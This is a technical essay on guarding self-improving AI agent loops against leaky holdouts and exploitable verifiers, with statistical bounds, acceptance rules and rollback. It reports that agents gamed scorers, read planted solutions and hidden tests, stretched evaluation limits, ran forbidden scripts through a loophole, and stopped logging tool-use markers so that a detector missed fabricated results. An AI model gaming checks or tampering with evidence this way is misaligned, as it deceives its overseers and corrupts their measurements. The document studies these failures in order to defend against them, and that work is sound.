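The Infinity Machine, which Ganesan described in October 2026, uses most of this design. Its agents work on problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller quantum circuit. Each agent gets up to about an hour in a fresh sandbox, where it writes and runs its own search code. In a second loop, a meta agent can propose changes to the system itself.

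Ganesan divides the system into a *genome*, which the agents may change, and a *kernel*, which they may not. The genome contains anything an agent might legitimately want to improve, including the prompts, the tools, lessons from earlier runs and the meta agent's own instructions. The kernel contains anything that would let an agent change its own grade, including the scoring programs, the hidden data, the archive of versions, the budget and the rules for accepting changes to the genome. It also keeps its own record of which tools the agents used. The sandboxes contain none of the kernel's code or passwords, and by default they have no network connection.

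Before the kernel grades a change to the genome, it runs a policy check. The change may touch at most 12 files, all of them genome files, and every kernel file must match the original byte for byte. If a change passes and then raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel holds it for a person to review, because a jump that large could reflect a real improvement or a problem with the scoring.

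The policy check has barely been used so far. Only one change that the system wrote for itself, a set of four short lessons about how to search, has reached grading, and the kernel rejected it because it doubled the cost. All of the system's discoveries came from the original genome. The paper therefore shows how to protect a kernel from a self-modifying agent, but it does not yet seriously test whether the protection holds.

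The division between public and private data has been used much more. The agents see a public score for each solution. Where a problem has hidden data, the kernel also computes a private score that no agent sees, and Ganesan reports that one. One task was to redesign a small chip component for multiplying matrices so that it used less energy. The agents measured their designs on one simulated workload, and the kernel measured them again on another. The best design used 128.8 femtojoules per operation on the public workload, down from 578.9 for the original, and 130.1 on the private one. The saving therefore didn't depend on the particular numbers the agents had seen.

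Some problems don't need a second, hidden set of data. If a program can check exactly whether a circuit does what it should, for example, more data adds no information. For these problems, the kernel reruns the same verifier in its own sandbox, which protects the result from tampering but can't reveal a fault in the verifier.

Rebuilding from source was the most expensive part of the design in one task, where the agents had to design a small language model. An agent could have submitted a model trained for longer than the rules allowed, so the kernel discarded any trained weights and trained each submission from scratch, for up to 30 minutes on an H100 graphics processor. Processor time for this task, including the agents' own trial runs, cost about $25 or more, while the language models that powered the agents cost $9.47. A spending limit at the cloud provider eventually stopped four of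 the runs.

Isolation also caused some problems. One scoring sandbox had a fixed 2-gigabyte memory limit, which was too low for a valid solution. The evaluation crashed, in effect a false reject, and Ganesan now sets the limit separately for each task. On the chip task, a full evaluation took 10 to 12 minutes, and the kernel repeated it every time it chose the same design as a parent. The kernel now saves the raw result and reuses it only if the verifier, solution, data and environment are all unchanged.

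### Four scorers that the agents gamed

The kernel kept the scoring programs out of the agents' reach, but on four occasions agents still obtained scores they hadn't earned, usually within a single round.

| Task | Gap in the scorer | What an agent submitted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest neural network that adds two 10-digit numbers | It counted only numbers labeled as parameters | A 5-parameter network with four of the parameters rewritten as constants, for a count of 1 | Constants that act as parameters now count |
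| Find the largest seven-qubit code, a scheme for protecting quantum data | It gave generous credit for near-misses | An invalid code of size 25, which scored 0.813 while a valid one of size 24 scored 0.800 | Only much closer near-misses earn credit |
| Find planets from dips in the brightness of stars | It set no physical limits | Dips 5 to 12 times as large as the star's entire light | Physical limits and extra tests |
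| The same task with the repaired scorer | It gave unlimited credit for stars that dimmed only once | 240 single dips and 39 pairs | A planet needs at least three dips, and credit for fewer has a cap |

In all four cases the agent submitted a candidate normally, and the scorer ran exactly as written. Stronger isolation would not have helped, because the problem was what the scorer rewarded.

Ganesan credits two defences with keeping the results trustworthy: the private scores, and tests of each verifier on known good and bad cases with an independent reviewer. In these four cases, the verifier tests probably mattered more. The one-parameter network adds hidden numbers correctly, so they would not have exposed it. The quantum task had an exact verifier, so its private score came from the same faulty formula as its public one. On the planet task, the first scorer inflated the hidden score almost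 as badly as the public one. Repairing it cut the score of one list of claims from 94.5 to 30.5 on the public data and from 77.5 to 21.75 on the hidden data.

Two verifiers remained exploitable for a full round of agent runs before Ganesan repaired them. Of 104 runs on the first fourteen problems, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from, and eight of those owed some or all of their gain to a scorer that later needed repair. A loop without a person watching would have built on those eight solutions.

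Agents had described two of the four gaps before Ganesan noticed them in the scores. The agents that shrank the adding network listed the constants as a risk when asked what a reviewer might object to. In the planet search, an agent wrote in its notebook that single dips offered extra credit because they had no cap, and then submitted 240 of them. The score shouldn't come from an agent's report, but reading the report is an easy way to find out what the scorer actually rewards.

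Ganesan saw no agent try to read the hidden data or escape its sandbox, but did not search the logs systematically for such attempts. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the tools

VeRO, by Ursekar and colleagues, sets a similar boundary. In it, one coding agent, the optimizer, improves the harness of another. The optimizer can edit the other agent's code, but it can't produce an official score. It submits a version number to an evaluation tool, which runs that version in a separate environment with fixed libraries, stores the results and deducts the run from a budget. File access rules keep the optimizer away from the scoring code, and the tool for viewing data doesn't show the final test set. VeRO uses that set only twice in each run, on the starting version and on the one it selects at the end, according to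 a blog post by Ursekar and colleagues.

In another test, without this machinery, they asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve a harness's score on a science benchmark and put the rules only in its prompt. It was to run at most eight evaluations on the training questions, leave the scoring code alone and not look at the test questions. Another model then read Claude Code's 258 messages and flagged ten violations.

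Four of the ten flags concern test questions that the optimizer printed along with their answers. The first time, it was waiting for another job and only wanted to see how the data was structured. The other six flags all refer to one overrun, in which the optimizer made ten training evaluations, counted them as nine because one was a repeat, and then argued that nine could pass as eight. The judge found no changes to the scoring code, although the optimizer was able to change it.

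Neither violation looks like a plan to cheat. In one case the optimizer was trying to learn the data format, and in the other it counted its evaluations too leniently. One run can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a capable agent may break a clear written rule during ordinary work. A program that counts the evaluations and blocks the ninth enforces the limit without relying on the agent to follow it.

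VeRO attaches its access rules to the optimizer's tools, while the Infinity Machine leaves the hidden files out of the sandbox. Rules on tools are convenient because a developer can add them to an existing agent such as Claude Code. But they cover only the tools they are attached to, so the developer has to reconsider access whenever the agent gets a new tool. If the hidden data can be kept on another machine, leaving it out of the sandbox is simpler and safer.

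VeRO also has a weakness that rules on local files can't fix. Its benchmarks are public, some of its optimizers can search the web, and Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an optimizer could copy the published answers into the code. Blocking the web would prevent the search, but the model may already have memorized the answers in training. The only way to be reasonably sure that test questions are hidden is to write new ones and never publish them.

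## What to tell the agent and when to accept a change

Each reply from the verifier reveals something about the hidden cases, even if the agent never sees the cases themselves. But the agent needs to know what went wrong before it can repair its work. The developer therefore has to decide how much each reply should contain, and also which results are good enough for a candidate to replace the incumbent.

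### Traces, scores and single bits

Suppose an agent submits the faulty interval-merging function that turns [1, 10] and [2, 3] into [1, 3]. The verifier could return a full trace of the failed case, with the input, the wrong output and the right one, and the agent would probably find the mistake at once. If the verifier returned only a score, such as 934 of 1,000 cases passed, the agent could tell whether its next edit helps, but not what to edit. The shortest response is a single bit, accept or reject.

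Traces help with repair, and they were probably part of why Claude Code did better with VeRO's tools than without them. But once the agent has seen the trace of a hidden case, that case no longer shows how the program does on unfamiliar inputs. The agent can write the right answer into its program, and even if it doesn't, it will keep editing until the case passes.

A score reveals less, but *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how someone can exploit it without knowing anything about the task. In the machine-learning competitions it studies, participants submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows each submission's accuracy. The attacker submits random yes/no answers, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each answer. The kept submissions agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these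 small advantages. With 1,000 hidden answers and 500 random submissions, the vote would score about 65%, but it would still get only half of any new answers right. A loop that keeps random edits whenever the score rises can inflate its score in much the same way by accident. This may partly explain why the game-playing agents in the SEAL experiment did worse on average when they could see their audit scores.

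The simplest solution is to use separate cases for repair and for acceptance. A developer with 1,200 cases could make 200 visible, with full traces, and hide the other 1,000. The hidden set would return only a single accept or reject for each candidate. The agent can run the visible cases without limit and submits a candidate once they all pass, so it needs fewer replies from the hidden set. If the hidden set rejects the candidate, the agent has little information about what to fix. The developer can then move one of the failed cases to the visible set and draw a new hidden case to replace it.

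*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a system, SEA, that makes a similar separation for SWE-bench tasks. A model writes tests for the behavior described in the issue, and SEA keeps only those that fail on the unrepaired code. The agent debugs against these tests, and the benchmark's own tests run once, at the end. Because the model-written tests can be wrong, the paper calls a patch that passes them "promising", never "resolved".

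### How much 50 replies can reveal

Let *J* be the share of all relevant inputs that a program handles correctly, and $\hat J$ the share it handles correctly in a random sample of *n* hidden cases. If the program doesn't depend on the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than *ε*:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat J-J|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05. With *n* = 1,000, this gives *ε* = $\sqrt{\ln 40/2000}$, or 4.3 percentage points.

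A program that the agent wrote after earlier replies does depend on the sample. But the replies can influence the agent only in a limited number of ways. After 50 one-bit replies there are $2^{50}$ possible sequences of accept and reject, and each sequence leads to one program. The union bound states that the chance of at least one misleading result among *N* programs is at most *N* times the chance for one, so

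$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With *N* = $2^{50}$, the possible error is 13.8 points. If the loop can accept at most five of the 50 candidates, far fewer sequences are possible:

$$N=\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{50}{i}=2{,}369{,}936,$$

and the possible error falls to 9.6 points. The same formula covers longer replies.

| Reply to each candidate | Possible replies | Possible error after 1 reply | After 50 replies |
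|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the 1,000 cases passed | $2^{1000}$ | 59 points | No useful limit |
| How many cases passed | 1,001 | 7.3 points | 42 points |
| Accept or reject | 2 | 4.7 points | 13.8 points |
| Accept or reject, with at most five acceptances | 2 | 4.7 points | 9.6 points |

These figures are upper limits, and the actual error will usually be much smaller. They also rest on four assumptions:

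- The hidden cases are independent random draws from the inputs that matter. A set of edge cases that a programmer picked by hand doesn't qualify.
- The replies are the only way in which the hidden cases influence the candidates. A reply that takes longer when a late case fails reveals more than one bit. So does a developer who reads the hidden failures and then rewrites the agent's prompt.
- The developer sets the limits of 50 replies and five acceptances in advance, and retires the hidden set once the loop reaches either one.
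- The verdict on each case is right. If the verifier misjudges touching intervals, $\hat J$ is an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

The limits are much tighter if a candidate has to pass every hidden case, as the merging function should. A program that fails on a fraction *ε* of inputs passes all *n* cases with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At 95% confidence, a single fixed program that passes 1,000 cases therefore fails on at most 0.3% of inputs. For a program the loop has accepted after 50 replies, the same union bound gives a limit of 3.7%, or 1.8% if at most five of those replies were acceptances.

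A developer who can generate cases doesn't need to reuse them. The verifier for the merging function can draw 1,000 new lists for every candidate, so earlier replies contain no information about the next test. The possible error is then 6.2 points, allowing for all 50 candidates at once. Reuse matters when new cases are hard to get, such as real GitHub issues or records that a person had to label. To bring the possible error back to 4.3 points with 50 one-bit replies on a reused set, the developer would need about 10,400 cases, or about 5,000 with the limit of five acceptances.

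### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Computer scientists worked out this theory for people who analyze the same data many times. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) generalizes the counting argument by showing that if *k* bits can describe all earlier replies, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most $2^k$. The paper's SparseValidate method builds on this to answer any yes/no question about the hidden data. Its guarantee relies on one of the two answers being rare, as acceptances are in the example with five out of 50.

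Their other method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst work freely with visible data and then check whether a result also holds on hidden data. If the averages on the two sets are close, Thresholdout only confirms this. If they differ, it returns an estimate of the hidden average with random noise added, so that the analyst can't work out the exact value. For a code agent, the averages could be the pass rates on visible and hidden cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows at most with the square of that size. The tighter limit therefore applies to candidates that do well only on the visible cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a later method that gives only yes/no answers and covers more kinds of hypotheses.

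A loop needs even less information if it only has to know whether a candidate beats the best one so far. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's mechanism for competitions, applies it. If $e_t$ is the error rate of submission *t* on the hidden set, the leaderboard shows

$$R_t=\begin{cases}e_t\text{, rounded to a multiple of }\eta & \text{if } e_t<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

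Suppose the step *η* is 2 points and the best error so far is 20%. A submission with an error of 19% leaves the board at 20%, so the participant can't tell it from a much worse one. A submission with an error of 16% changes the board to 16%. The board can improve only about 50 times before it reaches zero, however many submissions arrive, so the number of possible reply sequences stays small.

With *k* submissions and *n* hidden cases, the Ladder's worst-case error is proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can produce an error proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 1,000 cases, increasing *k* from 100 to 10,000 raises the Ladder's bound by about 12%, while the error from the attack can grow tenfold. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can do better than $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, but they couldn't close the gap between this limit and the Ladder's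 bound.

Choosing *η* in advance is difficult, so the paper adds a version that sets it from the data. This version compares the new submission with the best one case by case and requires an improvement of at least $s/\sqrt n$, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. With 1,000 cases, the required improvement is about 1.4 percentage points if the two programs disagree on 20% of cases, and less than half a point if they disagree on 2%.

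In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. But on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the two rankings were almost identical because the participants had hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people who only check whether their latest attempt is well above their best already behave much as the Ladder would make them. That offers less reassurance about an agent that submits thousands of candidates and reacts to every change in the score.

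The protection is also weaker if many participants have separate leaderboards. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A loop that runs 20 branches in parallel, each with its own incumbent, has a similar problem if the branches share what they learn. Keeping one incumbent for the whole loop avoids this but loses the variety that helped the DGM.

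### Agents that read their grading criteria

Besides the cases, an agent might learn from the verifier's code. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* with agents that write programs to control simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs using a library of skills and notes, which Claude Code with Opus 5.5 revised after each batch of attempts. In one setting, Claude Code learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it also read the code of the success criteria and received a score and a list of completed stages. After five rounds on five room layouts, the team tested each library on 20 layouts that neither setting had used.

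The criteria often included requirements that were missing from the instructions. In one task, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red one, but this requirement wasn't in the instruction. The criteria and the instruction differed in this or some other way on 16 of the 25 tasks. For these tasks, the team wrote a second set of criteria that covers only what is in the instruction, and judged the same attempts by both sets.

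| Attempts that succeeded | No library | Learned from success only | Also read the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks whose criteria match the instruction | 53.3% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| 16 other tasks, original criteria | 8.4% | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| The same 16 tasks, criteria rewritten to match the instruction | – | 47.2% | 45.0% |

Reading the criteria helped the agent only where the criteria differed from the instruction, and the advantage disappeared once the judging followed the instruction. Huang and colleagues also let the agent read the rewritten criteria on ten tasks. With the resulting library, the agent succeeded in 65.0% of attempts under those criteria but 13.5% under the original ones. On ten new tasks, agents succeeded in 71 of 200 attempts with libraries from agents that had read the original criteria, 80 with the success-only libraries, and 65 with no library.

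The sample is fairly small, the 95% interval for how much the advantage shrank runs from about 5 to 54 points, and the team wrote the new criteria itself. Still, the experiment suggests that hiding test cases doesn't stop an agent from fitting its work to the verifier's criteria. The test layouts were hidden in both settings, but the agent that had read the criteria did well on them under those criteria because it had learned a rule that also works on new cases. The leakage bound doesn't cover this, because it only concerns how well results on the hidden cases carry over to other cases judged by the same verifier.

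Developers should still state every real requirement in the instruction, because an agent can't be expected to guess that a blue button needs two presses. Huang and colleagues recommend this for benchmarks. For the merging function, the developer should give the agent all three conditions of the specification in plain words but withhold the checker's code and the hidden lists. If the agent then fails for a reason the specification doesn't cover, either the specification or the checker needs correcting.

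### Strict improvement and slack

Let *b* be the incumbent's score and *c* the candidate's, with higher scores better. The strictest common rule accepts a candidate only if

$$c>b.$$

This works well for exact measurements, such as the number of steps in a sorting network. With noisy scores, it accepts nearly half of all candidates that are no better than the incumbent. The developer can require a margin instead:

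$$c-b>z\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where *s* is again the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences. With *z* = 1, this is the self-adjusting Ladder's rule, and a fixed candidate of equal quality passes about 16% of the time. With *z* = 1.64, it passes about 5% of the time, and two programs that disagree on 20% of 1,000 cases must differ by at least 2.3 points. Wang and Qi recommend a rule of this kind, which accepts a change based on the lower end of its confidence interval, together with a separate set of tasks that the loop never uses for selection. They haven't yet compared the two measures on their own data.

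A strict rule also rejects useful changes that don't raise the score, such as a cleaner version of the code that makes later edits easier. A slack rule accepts any candidate that isn't worse by more than a tolerance *g*:

$$c\ge b-g.$$

SEAL's audit uses such a rule. The incumbent changes after every acceptance, so small losses can add up. After *m* acceptances, the score may have fallen by as much as *mg* without any change breaking the rule. If a loop allows each new version of the merging function to be 2% slower than the last, the function can take twice as long after 35 accepted changes, because $1.02^{35}\approx 2$.

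Comparing each candidate with the best version so far, rather than the latest, prevents this:

$$c\ge \max(b_0,b_1,\dots,b_m)-g.$$

The measured score then never falls more than *g* below its peak, however many changes the loop accepts. Huang and colleagues use this form. Their loop returns to the best earlier library when a batch of five attempts has at least two fewer successes than that library had. Two batches with the same empty library differed in at least 13% of attempts, so the tolerance of one success in five is less generous than it looks.

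The best score on record may be due to luck, in which case the rule can block candidates that are about as good, as happened in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*. The developer can reduce this risk by rerunning the best version on the same cases as each promising candidate. Slack should apply only to measurements such as speed or memory, so a faster merging function that gives one wrong answer still fails.

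### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Running an agent on 1,000 tasks is expensive, so a developer may want to stop as soon as the result looks clear. With an ordinary significance test, stopping early this way produces too many false findings. If two versions are equally good, and the developer applies a 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of finding one is about 19%.

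A confidence sequence solves this with an error margin that holds at every sample size at once. SEA uses one to decide on changes to its harness. It runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and records the difference in reward for each task, which lies between −1 and 1. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average difference after *n* tasks is within

$$m_n=\frac1n\sqrt{(w+n)\left(2\ln\frac2\delta+\ln\frac{w+n}{w}\right)}$$

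of the true difference, for every *n*. The constant *w* determines the sample size at which the margin is tightest. For *n* = 1,000, *δ* = 5% and a suitable *w* of 126, the margin is 10.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.6 points for a single look at a sample size fixed in advance, so the freedom to look at any time widens the margin by about a fifth.

If $\bar d$ is the average difference, SEA accepts a change when

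$$\bar d-m_n-\text{penalty}\ \ge\ -g.$$

The penalty grows with the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, because a change may alter the conditions under which SEA judges it. When *g* = 0, the rule requires convincing evidence of improvement. When *g* is positive, it requires only convincing evidence that any loss is small, which is still stricter than the plain slack rule.

A loop that tests many changes also needs to limit the chance of ever accepting a bad one. SEA divides a total error budget $\delta_0$ among the tests, and the *k*-th test gets

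$$\delta_k=\frac{\delta_0}{3.39\,k\,\ln^2(k+1)}.$$

The shares add up to $\delta_0$ even over an infinite series of tests, so the number of changes the loop will try doesn't have to be fixed in advance. With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence. With 1,000 tasks and *w* = 126, the margin grows from 10.9 points for the first test to 16.9 for the fiftieth.

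This guarantee covers repeated looks at new evidence, but it doesn't remove the leakage from an old hidden set if the agent has already adapted to replies about the same tasks. According to the paper, nobody has proved the whole method safe when the agent proposes its own changes and thereby influences the data.

So far, there is little evidence that the gate helps an agent improve. The paper's full runs, on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, left it out because each round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other parts combined. In a separate run with GPT-5.5, the gate accepted no changes. According to the paper, that run effectively repeated the control configuration, but it solved 36 tasks, more than any other run, while the control had solved 29. This seven-task difference between two runs of the same configuration is larger than the full system's reported gain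 of five tasks over the control. Rejecting changes seems reasonable with that much noise, but the agent won't improve if the gate rejects all of them.

### Undoing an accepted change

Any acceptance rule will let some bad changes through, so the loop needs a way to undo them. Wang and Qi compared two ways of doing this on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. As a baseline, they ran the original agent twice and got the same outcome on 95% of 20 test tasks. One way to undo a change to the agent's instructions was to restore the stored original. The restored agent's outcomes also agreed with the original's on 95% of tasks, so the old behavior had returned as far as they could measure.

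They then hid the original instructions and asked a model to write an undo, as a developer might have to after retraining a model without keeping the old weights. Its three attempts matched the original agent's outcomes on 75%, 83% and 90% of 30 training tasks. Two runs of the original agent agreed on 98% of them, so the undos fell short by 16 points on average. The comparison is imperfect because the stored copy and the undos faced different tasks, and the three undos were close variants of one another. The verifier also rejected all three, so none would have gone live. Still, storing every accepted version is worthwhile because it costs very little. Each copy should contain everything that affects behavior, including prompts, tools, saved lessons and the exact model version.

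Restoring a stored copy doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime. Wang and Qi tested the agent with each of three accepted changes on 50 tasks and compared the outcomes with the original agent's. Outcomes differed on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, an average of 17 percentage points above the 8% expected from chance alone. Across the three changes, 20 outcomes went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average score hardly changed.

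A rule based on the average score would show almost no difference here, although a customer's booking that used to work might now fail. To check for this, the developer can list the cases that the incumbent passes and the candidate fails, then run them several times to separate real losses from chance. If the agent acts on real accounts, starting with a small share of the traffic also helps. If 5% of customers get the new version and it changes 17% of outcomes, fewer than one customer in 100 is affected before the developer can restore the old version.

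## What a passing verdict can miss

Restoring an old version helps only if someone notices that the new one is worse, and some faults never show up in a verdict. The specification may leave out something the developer wants, or the search may find a candidate that exploits an error in the verifier. If the verdicts also train the model, such an error can change how the model behaves on other tasks. Even in theory, no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

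### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which patches to merge, and they look at more than the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

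Maintainers aren't fully consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%. On this scale, the models' merge rates averaged 24 points below their benchmark scores. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

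Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue, and some broke other code. Others worked but didn't follow the project's conventions or were needlessly long, and tests of the program's behavior can't detect those problems.

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, since they had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. Current agents may also do better, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also looked for the opposite error, where an acceptable patch fails the tests. Maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and accepted a patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audits would suggest many more false rejects, but METR's sample is small.

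Reading a random sample of accepted changes is the most direct way to find out what the tests miss. If a fifth of accepted changes are unfit to merge, a sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one. The developer can then turn some of the missing requirements, such as formatting rules, into checks and leave the rest to people or a model judge.

### Code that becomes harder to extend

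A messy patch does little harm if nobody touches that code again, but in a self-improvement loop each accepted version is the starting point for later ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents keep extending their own programs. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, 196 in total. The agent writes a program for the first stage and adds to it at every later one. It keeps the code but not the earlier conversation, and it never sees the tests.

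One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the next two add searches by code structure and automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. The instructions describe only the tool's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design. If the agent scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the first stage, it has to rework all of that logic at the second and again at the last.

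Orlanski and colleagues track two measures of quality. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function *f* has a mass

$$\text{mass}(f)=c(f)\sqrt{\ell(f)},$$

where *ℓ* is its number of lines and *c* its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with *c* above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten helpers with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160, and so do the helpers together, so erosion is 0.5. If the agent squeezes the next feature into the large function, bringing it to a complexity of 20 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 0.6.

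Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 went from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical code for each of seven command-line options.

No model passed every test at every stage of any problem. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. Between the first stage and the last, the share of programs that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, and the cost per stage more than doubled. Later features may be harder, so the decline doesn't prove that messy code caused the failures.

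Human code in 473 Python projects was cleaner than the agents' code, with average erosion of 0.34 compared with 0.68 and average verbosity of 0.19 compared with 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the human projects' histories. It rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but the rates are hard to compare because each agent step was a whole new feature, while each human step was the gap between two randomly sampled commits.

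Telling the agent to avoid bloated code lowered GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the number of stages with a full pass also dropped, from 29 to 18. Even with this instruction, the code usually got worse from stage to stage. Of the three models tested this way, only GPT 5.4 ended with cleaner code than it started with.

In a running loop, the signs of this decay are that accepted changes take more and more tokens and the largest function keeps growing, while the verdicts stay the same. The developer can add a limit on erosion to the acceptance rule, or set aside every tenth round for simplifying the code without changing any verdict. Orlanski and colleagues tested neither approach. Under a numerical limit, the agent may also cut a long function into pieces just below the threshold, which may be no easier to read. It is probably better to measure the problem directly by regularly having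 a fresh copy of the agent add the same small feature and recording how many tokens it uses. The decay matters for an agent that edits its own harness, because it has to work with that code in every round, but it matters little for a matrix-multiplication kernel that nobody will extend.

### When the search finds the verifier's errors

A self-improvement loop makes many attempts and keeps those that pass, so a gap in the verifier can decide the outcome even if a single careless patch would be unlikely to hit it. Such gaps are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections. Three leading models, which couldn't see the verifiers' code, were told to pass each task's verifier without solving the task. At least one of them succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). A model judge decided which passes were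 cheats, and a manual check of the first 49 tasks it flagged found no mistakes.

These models were trying to cheat, so the audit doesn't show how often agents cheat during ordinary work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured this by placing a folder with the reference solution and hidden tests where the agent could find it in each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and recording every access. Each agent tried all the tasks under five conditions, from no warning to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table shows the share of tasks on which each agent opened or changed the planted files.

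| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told that a leak may exist | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

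The first column probably overstates deliberate cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, reported this to the user and offered to redo the task without it. But whatever the agent intended, counting this pass would give a self-improvement loop no information about the agent's skill.

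A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. Gemini's rate rose, but the increase was small enough to be chance. More specific instructions worked much better, but developers can write them only for gaps they already know about, and closing those gaps is safer. Even an exact rule left a loophole. When told not to read the folder's contents, GLM-5.2 ran the scripts in it, reasoning that this was different from reading them.

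Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition. Under it, Kimi K3 used the leaked solution least often, in 11.8% of attempts. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts at a task used the leak would be about 70%. The leaked solution also makes an attempt more likely to pass, so the loop would tend to select those attempts. All these rates are lower limits, because the recording covers only the planted files.

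A model's rate of cheating also varies between benchmarks. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by writing code to satisfy the tests. The models did so on 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark for such behavior, they cheated at most 2% of the time. A developer therefore has to measure cheating on the loop's own tasks. Planting a decoy is an easy way to start, and Roth and colleagues provide a script that does it automatically for tasks in a common format. But an agent that leaves the decoy alone may still exploit other gaps.

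### A perfect score with the fault still in place

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without using the tool. Its output could show that all tests had passed when none had been run.

In one experiment, a system modified its own agents for 150 rounds, and each agent was scored from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented the model from inventing tool calls and their results. The agent's code wrote special markers to the log whenever it actually used a tool, so a marker in the model's ordinary text meant that the model was imitating a tool call. One agent reached 1.67 legitimately, partly by removing invented calls from the text. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because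 it had stopped writing the markers, against its instructions. The detector then found nothing, although the model was still inventing results.

A rule that keeps the highest score would have chosen the second agent. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code, and they report that agents able to read that code gamed the score more often. Hiding the detector's code couldn't solve the problem here, because the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence. A log kept by the sandbox, which has to run every real tool call, would have been much harder to defeat.

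In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote kernels for graphics processors, claiming speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that one of the kernels was slower than the code it was meant to replace. The company then acknowledged that its system had found a gap in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

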